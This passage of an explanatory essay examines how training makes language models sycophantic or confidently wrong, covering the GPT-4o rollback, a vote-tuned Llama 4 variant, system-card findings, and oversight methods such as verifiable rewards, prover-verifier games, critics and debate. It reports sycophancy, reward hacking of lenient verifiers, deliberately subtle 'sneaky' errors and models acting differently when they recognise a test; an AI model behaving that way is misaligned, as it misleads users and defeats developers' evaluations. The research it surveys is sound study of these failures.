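Human approval had a clearer role in an episode a year earlier. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users then used, and began withdrawing it on April 28. In a short first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which had made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous". In a fuller account on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it said that besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative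 emotions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

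An invented example shows how this can happen even if the primary signal still counts for most of the reward. Suppose the total is a weighted sum,

R = w₁·r₁ + w₂·r₂

where r₁ is the primary signal and r₂ comes from users' thumbs. Compared with a candid answer, a flattering one scores 0.3 lower on r₁ and 0.5 higher on r₂.

| Weight on primary signal | Weight on thumbs | Flattering answer's advantage | Effect on its odds with β at 0.1 |
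|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.22 | falls to about a ninth |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | +0.02 | rises by about 22% |

In the second row, the primary signal still has the larger weight, but it no longer prevents flattery. OpenAI hasn't disclosed its real weights or whether it combines the signals this way.

Several checks before the release failed to stop it. OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model in an A/B test and seemed to like it, but this wasn't an independent check because OpenAI judged the test by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If people reward flattery with a thumbs-up, flattery will raise both the training reward and the test result. Similarly, real customers rated the simulated shop's assistants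 almost equally until they learned what they had bought.

The only warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, whose job was to judge the model. They reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI relied on users' reactions instead, and a week later called this the wrong decision.

It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behavioural problems such as deception or unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, to consider an optional trial phase for interested users, and to revise how it uses feedback to emphasise long-term satisfaction. The last change resembles the hindsight ratings in Liang and colleagues' shop, and would likewise miss bad advice that users never discover.

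The episode shows that a model can please its users, pass its developer's tests and still behave in ways the developer considers unacceptable. The evidence about the cause is weaker. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It changed several things at once and didn't publish a comparison with a model trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

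The episode also doesn't support a simple claim that human feedback produces flattery. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings came from users, and OpenAI doesn't say what its primary signal was made of. If it included paid annotators' comparisons, then one kind of human feedback was restraining the flattery that another kind encouraged.

### A version of Llama 4 tuned for votes

Companies can also tune a model for approval on purpose. In its April 2025 launch announcement for Llama 4, which Willison reproduces, Meta reported a score of 1417 for the Maverick model on the LMArena leaderboard (formerly Chatbot Arena). The score belonged to "an experimental chat version", which was different from the version Meta released for download.

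LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It changed its rules and released more than 2,000 of the model's contests, including the prompts, answers and votes. The Decoder (2025) reported that the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

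LMArena also tested the ordinary version of Maverick. AINews reported that it placed below three older models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. A user's post included in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put it 32nd. Meta replied that it experiments with many variants and had optimised the experimental version for "conversationality". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules hadn't specifically forbidden customised versions and that the model's leaderboard name included the word "Experimental".

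The argument was mostly about disclosure, but the two rankings are also evidence about the effect of form. Comparing two versions of Maverick is fairer than comparing different companies' models, which differ in size, data and much else. The version tuned for conversation did far better with voters, but its rank fell when Arena later corrected for style, which suggests that some of those votes were due to presentation.

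However, the experimental version may have given better answers as well as more cheerful ones. "Optimised for conversationality" could describe RLHF, supervised fine-tuning on chatty examples or a mixture of the two, so we can't tell which kind of training was used.

### Model families before and after fine-tuning

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) made a broader comparison of released models in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, testing 32 models from OpenAI's GPT series, Meta's LLaMA series and the open BLOOM project. Some were only pretrained, while others had also been through fine-tuning or RLHF. All of them date from 2023 or earlier, so the results describe older systems.

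The questions covered additions, scrambled words, geography, science and practical tasks such as rearranging a schedule. Zhou and colleagues sorted about 4.2 million answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant ones. The fine-tuned models were correct more often than the raw ones. They were also incorrect more often, because they avoided far fewer questions. Zhou and colleagues measured this with the share of failures that are wrong answers:

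incorrect / (avoidant + incorrect)

These invented figures show how accuracy and that share can rise together:

| | Correct | Avoidant | Incorrect | Wrong answers as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 30% | 50% | 20% | 29% |
| After fine-tuning | 55% | 5% | 40% | 89% |

The second model gives more right answers, but when it fails, it almost always gives a wrong answer instead of no answer. In most cases, errors increased faster than avoidance as questions got harder.

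Zhou and colleagues also asked people to judge whether outputs were correct. Futurism reports that participants misjudged between 10% and 40% of the outputs. They often accepted wrong answers, even to questions they could recognise as difficult. They judged answers reliably only for easy additions and a wider range of scrambled words, where checking an answer is simple.

The finding about plausible wrong answers is well supported for these models, but it is weak evidence about RLHF. Only nine pairs of models matched exactly in size and pretraining. Six were BLOOM pairs, in which the fine-tuning used examples of many tasks and no human preferences. The other three were Llama 2 pairs, in which the fine-tuning combined RLHF with supervised safety training. Zhou and colleagues report that their observations also apply to BLOOM, so fine-tuning without RLHF can apparently make a model more likely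 to give wrong answers.

The study's definition of avoidance includes any output that isn't an answer, which makes the raw models look more cautious than they were. A raw model that responds to a sum by writing another sum counts as avoiding the question, although this isn't a sign of caution. Some of the fall in avoidance therefore came from models learning to answer questions. When the fine-tuned models did avoid a question, they were more likely than the raw models to admit ignorance, though not consistently. The fall in avoidance still matters to users, because they can easily see that an irrelevant sum isn't an answer.

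Independent experts raised other objections in Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024). Andreas Kaltenbrunner doubted that many people use language models for tasks such as scrambled words, additions or geographical information, and noted that the paper did not include OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering. Pablo Haya Coll tried the paper's example prompts on o1-preview and saw a significant improvement. Zhou and colleagues responded to the omission by collecting dozens of examples in which o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other newer models still showed the problems. These findings can both be right, because selected examples can show that a model sometimes fails or succeeds, but not how often.

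Newer models such as ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek also overgeneralised more than older ones when summarising science. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* describes how chatbots turned limited findings into general ones, for example by extending a result from a particular sample to everyone. Asking for accuracy appeared to make the problem worse. Leaving out a qualification makes a sentence shorter and more confident, so a preference for form could encourage this error. The researchers, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee, suggest that models may learn the habit from human authors, who also overgeneralise, and that the way people interact with chatbots may contribute. Comparing released models can't separate these possible causes.

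### What developers measured in 2026

Developers now test for sycophancy and overconfidence and publish some results in system cards, the safety and capability reports that accompany new models. The June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes hallucination and sycophancy as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic also found slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Measuring both is sensible because a model could lower its sycophancy score by disagreeing with everyone, even users who are right. The slight increase doesn't show that Sonnet 5 did this.

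Other cards from 2026 also report progress, though unevenly. Mashable's *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) describes Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.7 was less sycophantic than both its predecessors and competing models. A digest by hugobowne, in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, gives figures for Claude Mythos Preview:

| Test | Best earlier Claude model | Claude Mythos Preview |
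|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to factual questions (SimpleQA Verified) | about 46% | 70.2% |
| Honesty when a question rests on a false premise | 76.0% | 80.0% |
| Honesty under pressure (MASK) | 95.4% | 95.4% |

The model knew much more, but it was only a little better at handling questions based on a mistaken assumption. The tests measure different things, so the gains aren't strictly comparable, and a score of 95.4% leaves little room to improve. Still, the figures are no reason to expect a model to become more honest just because it knows more.

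Claude Opus 5 is the clearest recent example of unfounded confidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports in its summary "a surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. If Anthropic measured that uncertainty correctly, the tone of the answers failed to convey it, which is a more specific problem than being wrong.

Opus 5 also made up factual claims slightly more often than Opus 4.8, despite being more accurate overall. Both can be true if the newer model attempts questions that the older one would have declined. For example, on 100 questions, a model might go from 60 right answers, 15 wrong ones and 25 refusals to 70, 18 and 12. To tell whether this happened with Opus 5, we would need to know how often each model declined to answer. Anthropic pays crowd workers to choose between outputs, among other tasks, but its summary doesn't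 attribute the overconfidence to their choices.

Greater accuracy may also make people less careful. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) warns that users might stop checking answers once an AI system is right often enough, though it doesn't measure whether they do. In a hypothetical case, if a model's error rate fell from 20% to 10% but readers missed 80% of the errors instead of 40%, they would still accept wrong answers 8% of the time.

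System cards can't easily show how often models fail in ordinary use. OpenAI built some of the safety tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) from conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and it cautions that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Results from a sycophancy test made from difficult cases would be unrepresentative too. OpenAI also advises against comparing most scores with those in earlier cards, because its test data and grading methods change.

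Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Sonnet 5's outputs mentioned the possibility of being evaluated significantly more often than those of earlier Claude models. OpenAI now tracks how often Astra reasons about how it will be graded or monitored. A model that recognises a sycophancy test could be more candid there than in ordinary conversation, and its score would then understate its usual sycophancy.

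To estimate how often users receive convincing wrong answers, researchers would need a random sample of real conversations and graders with the time and knowledge to check them. To find which training stage is responsible, they would need to compare copies of one model saved after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning and at several points during reinforcement learning. Anthropic already tests multiple snapshots from training for catastrophic risks. If it also gave those snapshots questions with known answers and recorded how confident each reply sounded, it could see when confidence began to exceed accuracy.

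## What changes when the reward checks more than appearance

If raters reward polish because they can't check an answer, a reward that depends on checking the answer should favour substance. Two earlier results fit this prediction. The shop assistants served customers better after training on hindsight ratings, and accuracy on the reading task rose once the policy and the reward model were given the full story. Other researchers have removed people's impressions from the reward, or helped people see what they would otherwise miss.

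### Rewards from a program

A verifiable reward comes from a check that a program can run. According to the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), algebra software can compare a mathematical answer with the known one, unit tests can check code, a proof assistant can check a proof, and a database can confirm some facts. Training then maximises

E[verify(y, y*)] − β·KL(π‖π₀)

where y* is the reference answer and verify(y, y*) is 1 if the program accepts the answer y and 0 if it doesn't. This is the RLHF objective with the program's verdict in place of the reward model's score. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) credits this method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), with driving the recent progress of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

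In the worked example about polish, suppose correctness earns 1.0 and polish earns nothing. Even when wrong answers start out more polished, accuracy rises from 60% to 99%, and polished wrong answers fall from 14% to 0.4% of all answers.

Real models have improved too. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked several models how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained with verifiable rewards, spelled out the word and found one. This is a very small test, and R1 may have done better only because it reasons at length. In a cleaner comparison, Wen and colleagues' models became more accurate when trained on the true reward.

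### Passing the check without doing the task

The textbook correctly says that RLVR fails only when answers pass the check without being correct, but such answers can be common. The checking program gives them the same reward as correct answers, so on any single prompt, the best possible policy keeps the original ratio of correct answers to wrong ones that pass. If a model solves an easy problem 60% of the time and passes with a wrong answer 2% of the time, optimisation can raise its accuracy to at most about 97%. If it solves a hard problem 1% of the time and passes with a wrong answer 4% of the time, the limit is 20%, and the other 80% of its answers will be wrong but still pass.

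For example, a model might have to infer a general rule from labelled examples. If the program tests the rule only on those examples, a "rule" that just lists them will pass.

Researchers disagree about how much training adds to this problem. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two accounts. In one, RLVR tolerates a checking program that is wrong up to 20% of the time, and any hacking comes from the base model. In the other, training amplifies even a trace of hacking. The disagreement is probably due in part to the kind of error studied, because some of the evidence for the second account concerns systematic errors. A policy can learn to exploit systematic errors but not random ones, as with human raters.

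In the paper's experiments, hacking increased with a shortcut's "universality", roughly how widely it works across prompts. The effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model, so it seems to depend on the model carrying over what it learns from one prompt to others. My calculation for a single prompt leaves this factor out.

Checks on the final answer also don't test how the model reached it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* studies this in a setting where a program can check whether each decision was right and whether the model made it for the right reason. The researchers corrupted one stage of the reward at a time. In every replication run, training on a verifier that was too lenient led to lower true reward than training on the exact reward, though the difference wasn't always statistically significant.

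Developers may be unable to see such a loss in the training data, because the program records the same pass for a correct answer and a shortcut. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves limits on what developers can learn from the program's feedback alone. It proposes auditing some responses for correctness and using the results to adjust training. In simple one-step decision problems, this reduced hacking and increased correctness.

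Some programs check only form. Suppose a user asks for a letter of complaint that contains the word "refund" three times. A program that only counts the word would also accept nonsense that contains it three times. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes how earlier researchers addressed this problem by adding a preference reward model or a language model that checks whether the response does what the user intended. Both need extra memory and computation during training.

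In these cases, developers use a judgement of overall quality to correct an automatic check. A person reading the page of nonsense can tell at once that it isn't a letter, so replacing that person with a program can make the reward depend more on form.

### Correct answers that people can't follow

Even an accurate check of the final answer can make a model's solutions harder to understand. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and they eventually became largely unintelligible.

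OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that contractors given 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, which is where readers most need to notice mistakes.

This is good evidence that form has value of its own. If a solution sets out its steps clearly, a reader can find the step that fails. A developer who removed all credit for clear structure to stop raters from rewarding polish could make the model's errors harder to catch.

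Kirchner and colleagues tried to keep solutions readable by training two models against each other. A *prover* writes solutions, and a much smaller *verifier* estimates whether they are correct. The verifier is typically pretrained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute. It learns from pairs of solutions, as a reward model does, but the labels come from known answers instead of people's choices.

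The prover sometimes has instructions to be helpful and sometimes to be "sneaky". Let V be the verifier's score for a solution, minus the average score for the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role. The rewards are:

| Prover's role | Correct, V above zero | Wrong, V above zero | V zero or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | V | −V | −1 |
| Sneaky | −V | V | −1 |

After each round, the researchers retrain the verifier with the new solutions added to its training data, so a trick that worked in one round is less likely to work in the next. The sneaky prover therefore has to make subtler mistakes. One problem asks for the age of a girl's father, who is five times as old as she is. She is three times as old as Aliya, who is 3, so the answer is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly calculated that the girl was 9 but multiplied 5 by 9 and got 36. By the third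 round, its arithmetic was right, but it had made the girl five times as old as Aliya instead of three times, so it gave the father's age as 75.

The helpful prover ended up substantially more accurate than the original model and just as easy for contractors to judge. Its accuracy gain was about half the gain from rewarding correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call the difference a *legibility tax*.

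Oddly, the helpful prover can be penalised more for a correct solution than for a wrong one. It loses only 0.2 for a wrong solution with a V of 0.2, but 1 for a correct solution that scores below average. The researchers also tried a version that put correctness first, but it worked less well. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers quickly developed different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without learning to recognise mistakes.

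In another version, the prover's reward was just the verifier's score. Accuracy could fall below 20% within a round, and when it did, the researchers stopped and retrained the verifier. Although the verifier had learned from correct labels rather than human opinion, the prover still found wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly, so better labels alone don't protect a reward model from exploitation. Over several rounds, though, most verifiers became harder to exploit.

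All this evidence comes from one set of easy maths problems with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues also acknowledge design flaws in the pilot studies where people judged solutions from the sneaky prover and from a model trained only on the verifier's score.

The tax may also be avoidable. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes training one model to find correct solutions and a second to translate them into a form that a weaker system can check, without changing the answer. The translation does not have to show how the first model found its answer. This hardly matters for a maths problem, because a proof's validity does not depend on how it was found. It would matter more if someone wanted to know why a model had recommended a particular treatment.

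### Helping people find errors

When no program can check an answer, developers can help people check it. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that evaluators found flaws in summaries much more often when they could read a model's critiques. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes critiques of ChatGPT's code.

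OpenAI used RLHF to train CriticGPT to critique code, so raters could have rewarded critiques that merely sounded expert. To prevent this, contractors usually began by inserting a subtle bug into the code and writing an explanation of it. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, and because they had inserted the bug themselves, they could tell whether each critique had found it.

Critics trained without these planted bugs did much worse in automated tests. This supports the idea that RLHF rewards substance when raters know what to look for. The comparison is imperfect because unaltered answers often contain no serious bug, which leaves less for a critic to learn.

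In OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than contractors working alone, even though the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience, spent about 50 minutes on each example and could run the code. It also invented more bugs than they did. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive reviews than those who worked alone, and their reviews included fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own. A second reviewer preferred the assisted reviews to the unassisted ones more than 60% of the time.

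McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer along with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second reviewers rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time.

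The 24% appears to cover only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, in which case the comparison exaggerates the benefit. If CriticGPT flagged a quarter of the answers rated flawless, for instance, 24% of those would be 6% of the total. The result still shows that RLHF data contained serious errors that the original raters had missed.

McAleese and colleagues did not train a new ChatGPT on the assisted ratings, so it is unknown whether those ratings would have produced a better model. They warn that critics could introduce consistent new biases. Raters who all read the same critic may also make the same mistakes.

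An assistant can also be least reliable where people most need it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people fact-checked sentences on which an AI system had relatively low confidence. The system was significantly less accurate than they were on those sentences, so its verdicts could have misled them, though the sources it found might still have been useful. *Confirmation bias* (2025) concludes that it is hard to help people meaningfully once they have seen an answer from a system that is usually right.

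### Debate between two models

A critic gives people one more opinion to assess. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on hard questions about science-fiction stories from QuALITY, the dataset Wen and colleagues used. The debaters had the story and the judges didn't, but a tool showed the judges which quotations matched it word for word.

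For comparison, judges also questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The table shows how often judges picked the right one of the two answers.

| Judges | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The 88% figure is close to the 89% accuracy of people who could read the stories and answered a similar set of questions. The comparison with a single adviser is less realistic, because a real assistant normally argues for the answer it rates most likely, not one that the researchers assign at random.

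Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 arguments and keeping the one that a language model found most convincing. Selecting for approval in this way made language-model judges less accurate when they heard from a single adviser, but more accurate in debates, where another model argued back.

The reason seems to be that the debater with the right answer gained more from the extra persuasiveness, since the story contained better evidence for its side. That advantage depends on the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater could invent a version of the story that made the wrong answer correct, and the judge couldn't tell.

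Debate has also helped people judge claims about the real world, though the gain was smaller. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 significantly more accurately after a debate than after hearing from one adviser, and those who already held mainstream beliefs benefited most. With debate, human judges were 70.1% accurate overall, compared with 78.5% for language models instructed to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs.

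*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) measured judges' beliefs beforehand to separate the effect of the debate from existing knowledge. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The paper also claims that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that result has a p-value of 1.0, so it is no evidence of a real effect.

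Weaker AI judges did not improve in the same way. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) gives more reason for optimism about them, but it examines whether debate helps a weaker judge produce better labels for training a stronger model, not whether the judge corrects its earlier beliefs. It also cites a study of four oversight games in which debate worked best for a given gap in ability between the judge and the model, though every method worked less well as the model became stronger.

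### Rubrics and model judges

Many tasks have no known answer and would be too expensive for people to debate. Developers often give these tasks to a language model that acts as judge, sometimes with a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good response. A simple rubric reward is

R = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ)/(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where cᵢ is 1 if the judge decides that the response meets criterion i, and wᵢ is that criterion's weight. For a question about a new medicine, the criteria might include naming the main side effects and asking about other drugs the patient takes.

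With a rubric, the judge checks for specific content, so a fluent answer that omits it should score badly. But the policy only has to satisfy the criteria as the judge reads them, and nobody can list everything that makes an answer good. In *Rubric Dropout*, for example, the rubric score kept rising after the gold score started to fall.

Model judges can also accept text that looks like reasoning but contains none. Some of their other biases are easier to control. Khan and colleagues found that their model judges favoured longer arguments and were affected by the order of the debaters, so the researchers set strict word limits and ran each debate twice, reversing the order the second time.

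*EduPanel* (2026) suggests that people who review a model judge's decisions catch only some of its mistakes. Its judge is a system of three language-model agents that rates teaching videos. When researchers planted errors in the system's ratings, experts caught 44% of them and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct ratings. After seeing the system's ratings, the experts revised only 21% of their own where the system was wrong and 17% where it was right. A developer who trained only on the experts' final ratings would therefore lose much of what the experts had noticed.

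### Scoring that rewards guessing

Even with a perfect answer key, a test can reward false confidence because of how it scores "I don't know". Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a model guesses correctly with probability p, its expected score is p for guessing and 0 for admitting ignorance, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts. Under this scoring, each wrong date would get 0, the same as "I don't know".

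"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers with a rubric, whose scale suggests that admitting ignorance could score lower than a "fair" answer with invented facts. Language models that grade answers may also accept an incorrect bluff as correct.

Kalai and colleagues argue that developers optimise their models to do well on such benchmarks, so the models remain "in 'test-taking' mode". The same reasoning applies to RLVR if the program gives 0 to both a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance. Suppose a model's guesses on unfamiliar questions are right 20% of the time, and training can only change how often it guesses. With β at 0.25, the best possible policy multiplies the odds of guessing by e^(0.2/0.25), or about 2.2.

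Their remedy is to choose a confidence target t, state it in the question, and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a target of 50%, a wrong answer costs 1 point, and with a target of 90% it costs 9. In the example above, a target of 50% lowers the average score for guessing to −0.6, and the odds of guessing fall to about a eleventh of what they were instead of doubling.

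Stating the confidence target matters because the right amount of caution depends on the task. Someone brainstorming titles for a novel may want a model's best guess, while a pharmacist checking a dose will want an answer only if it is almost certainly correct. A model given the target can adjust how readily it answers, and researchers can test whether it does by comparing its accuracy and error rates at different targets.

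Kalai and colleagues offer a mathematical argument and a survey of benchmarks but no training experiment, so they don't show how much of any model's overconfidence comes from scoring. They also cite research in which RLHF reduced some falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) treats scoring and human preferences as complementary explanations for why models make things up. A confident wrong answer from a released model is therefore weak evidence about human raters, because scoring that gives no credit for "I don't know" could have produced the same habit.
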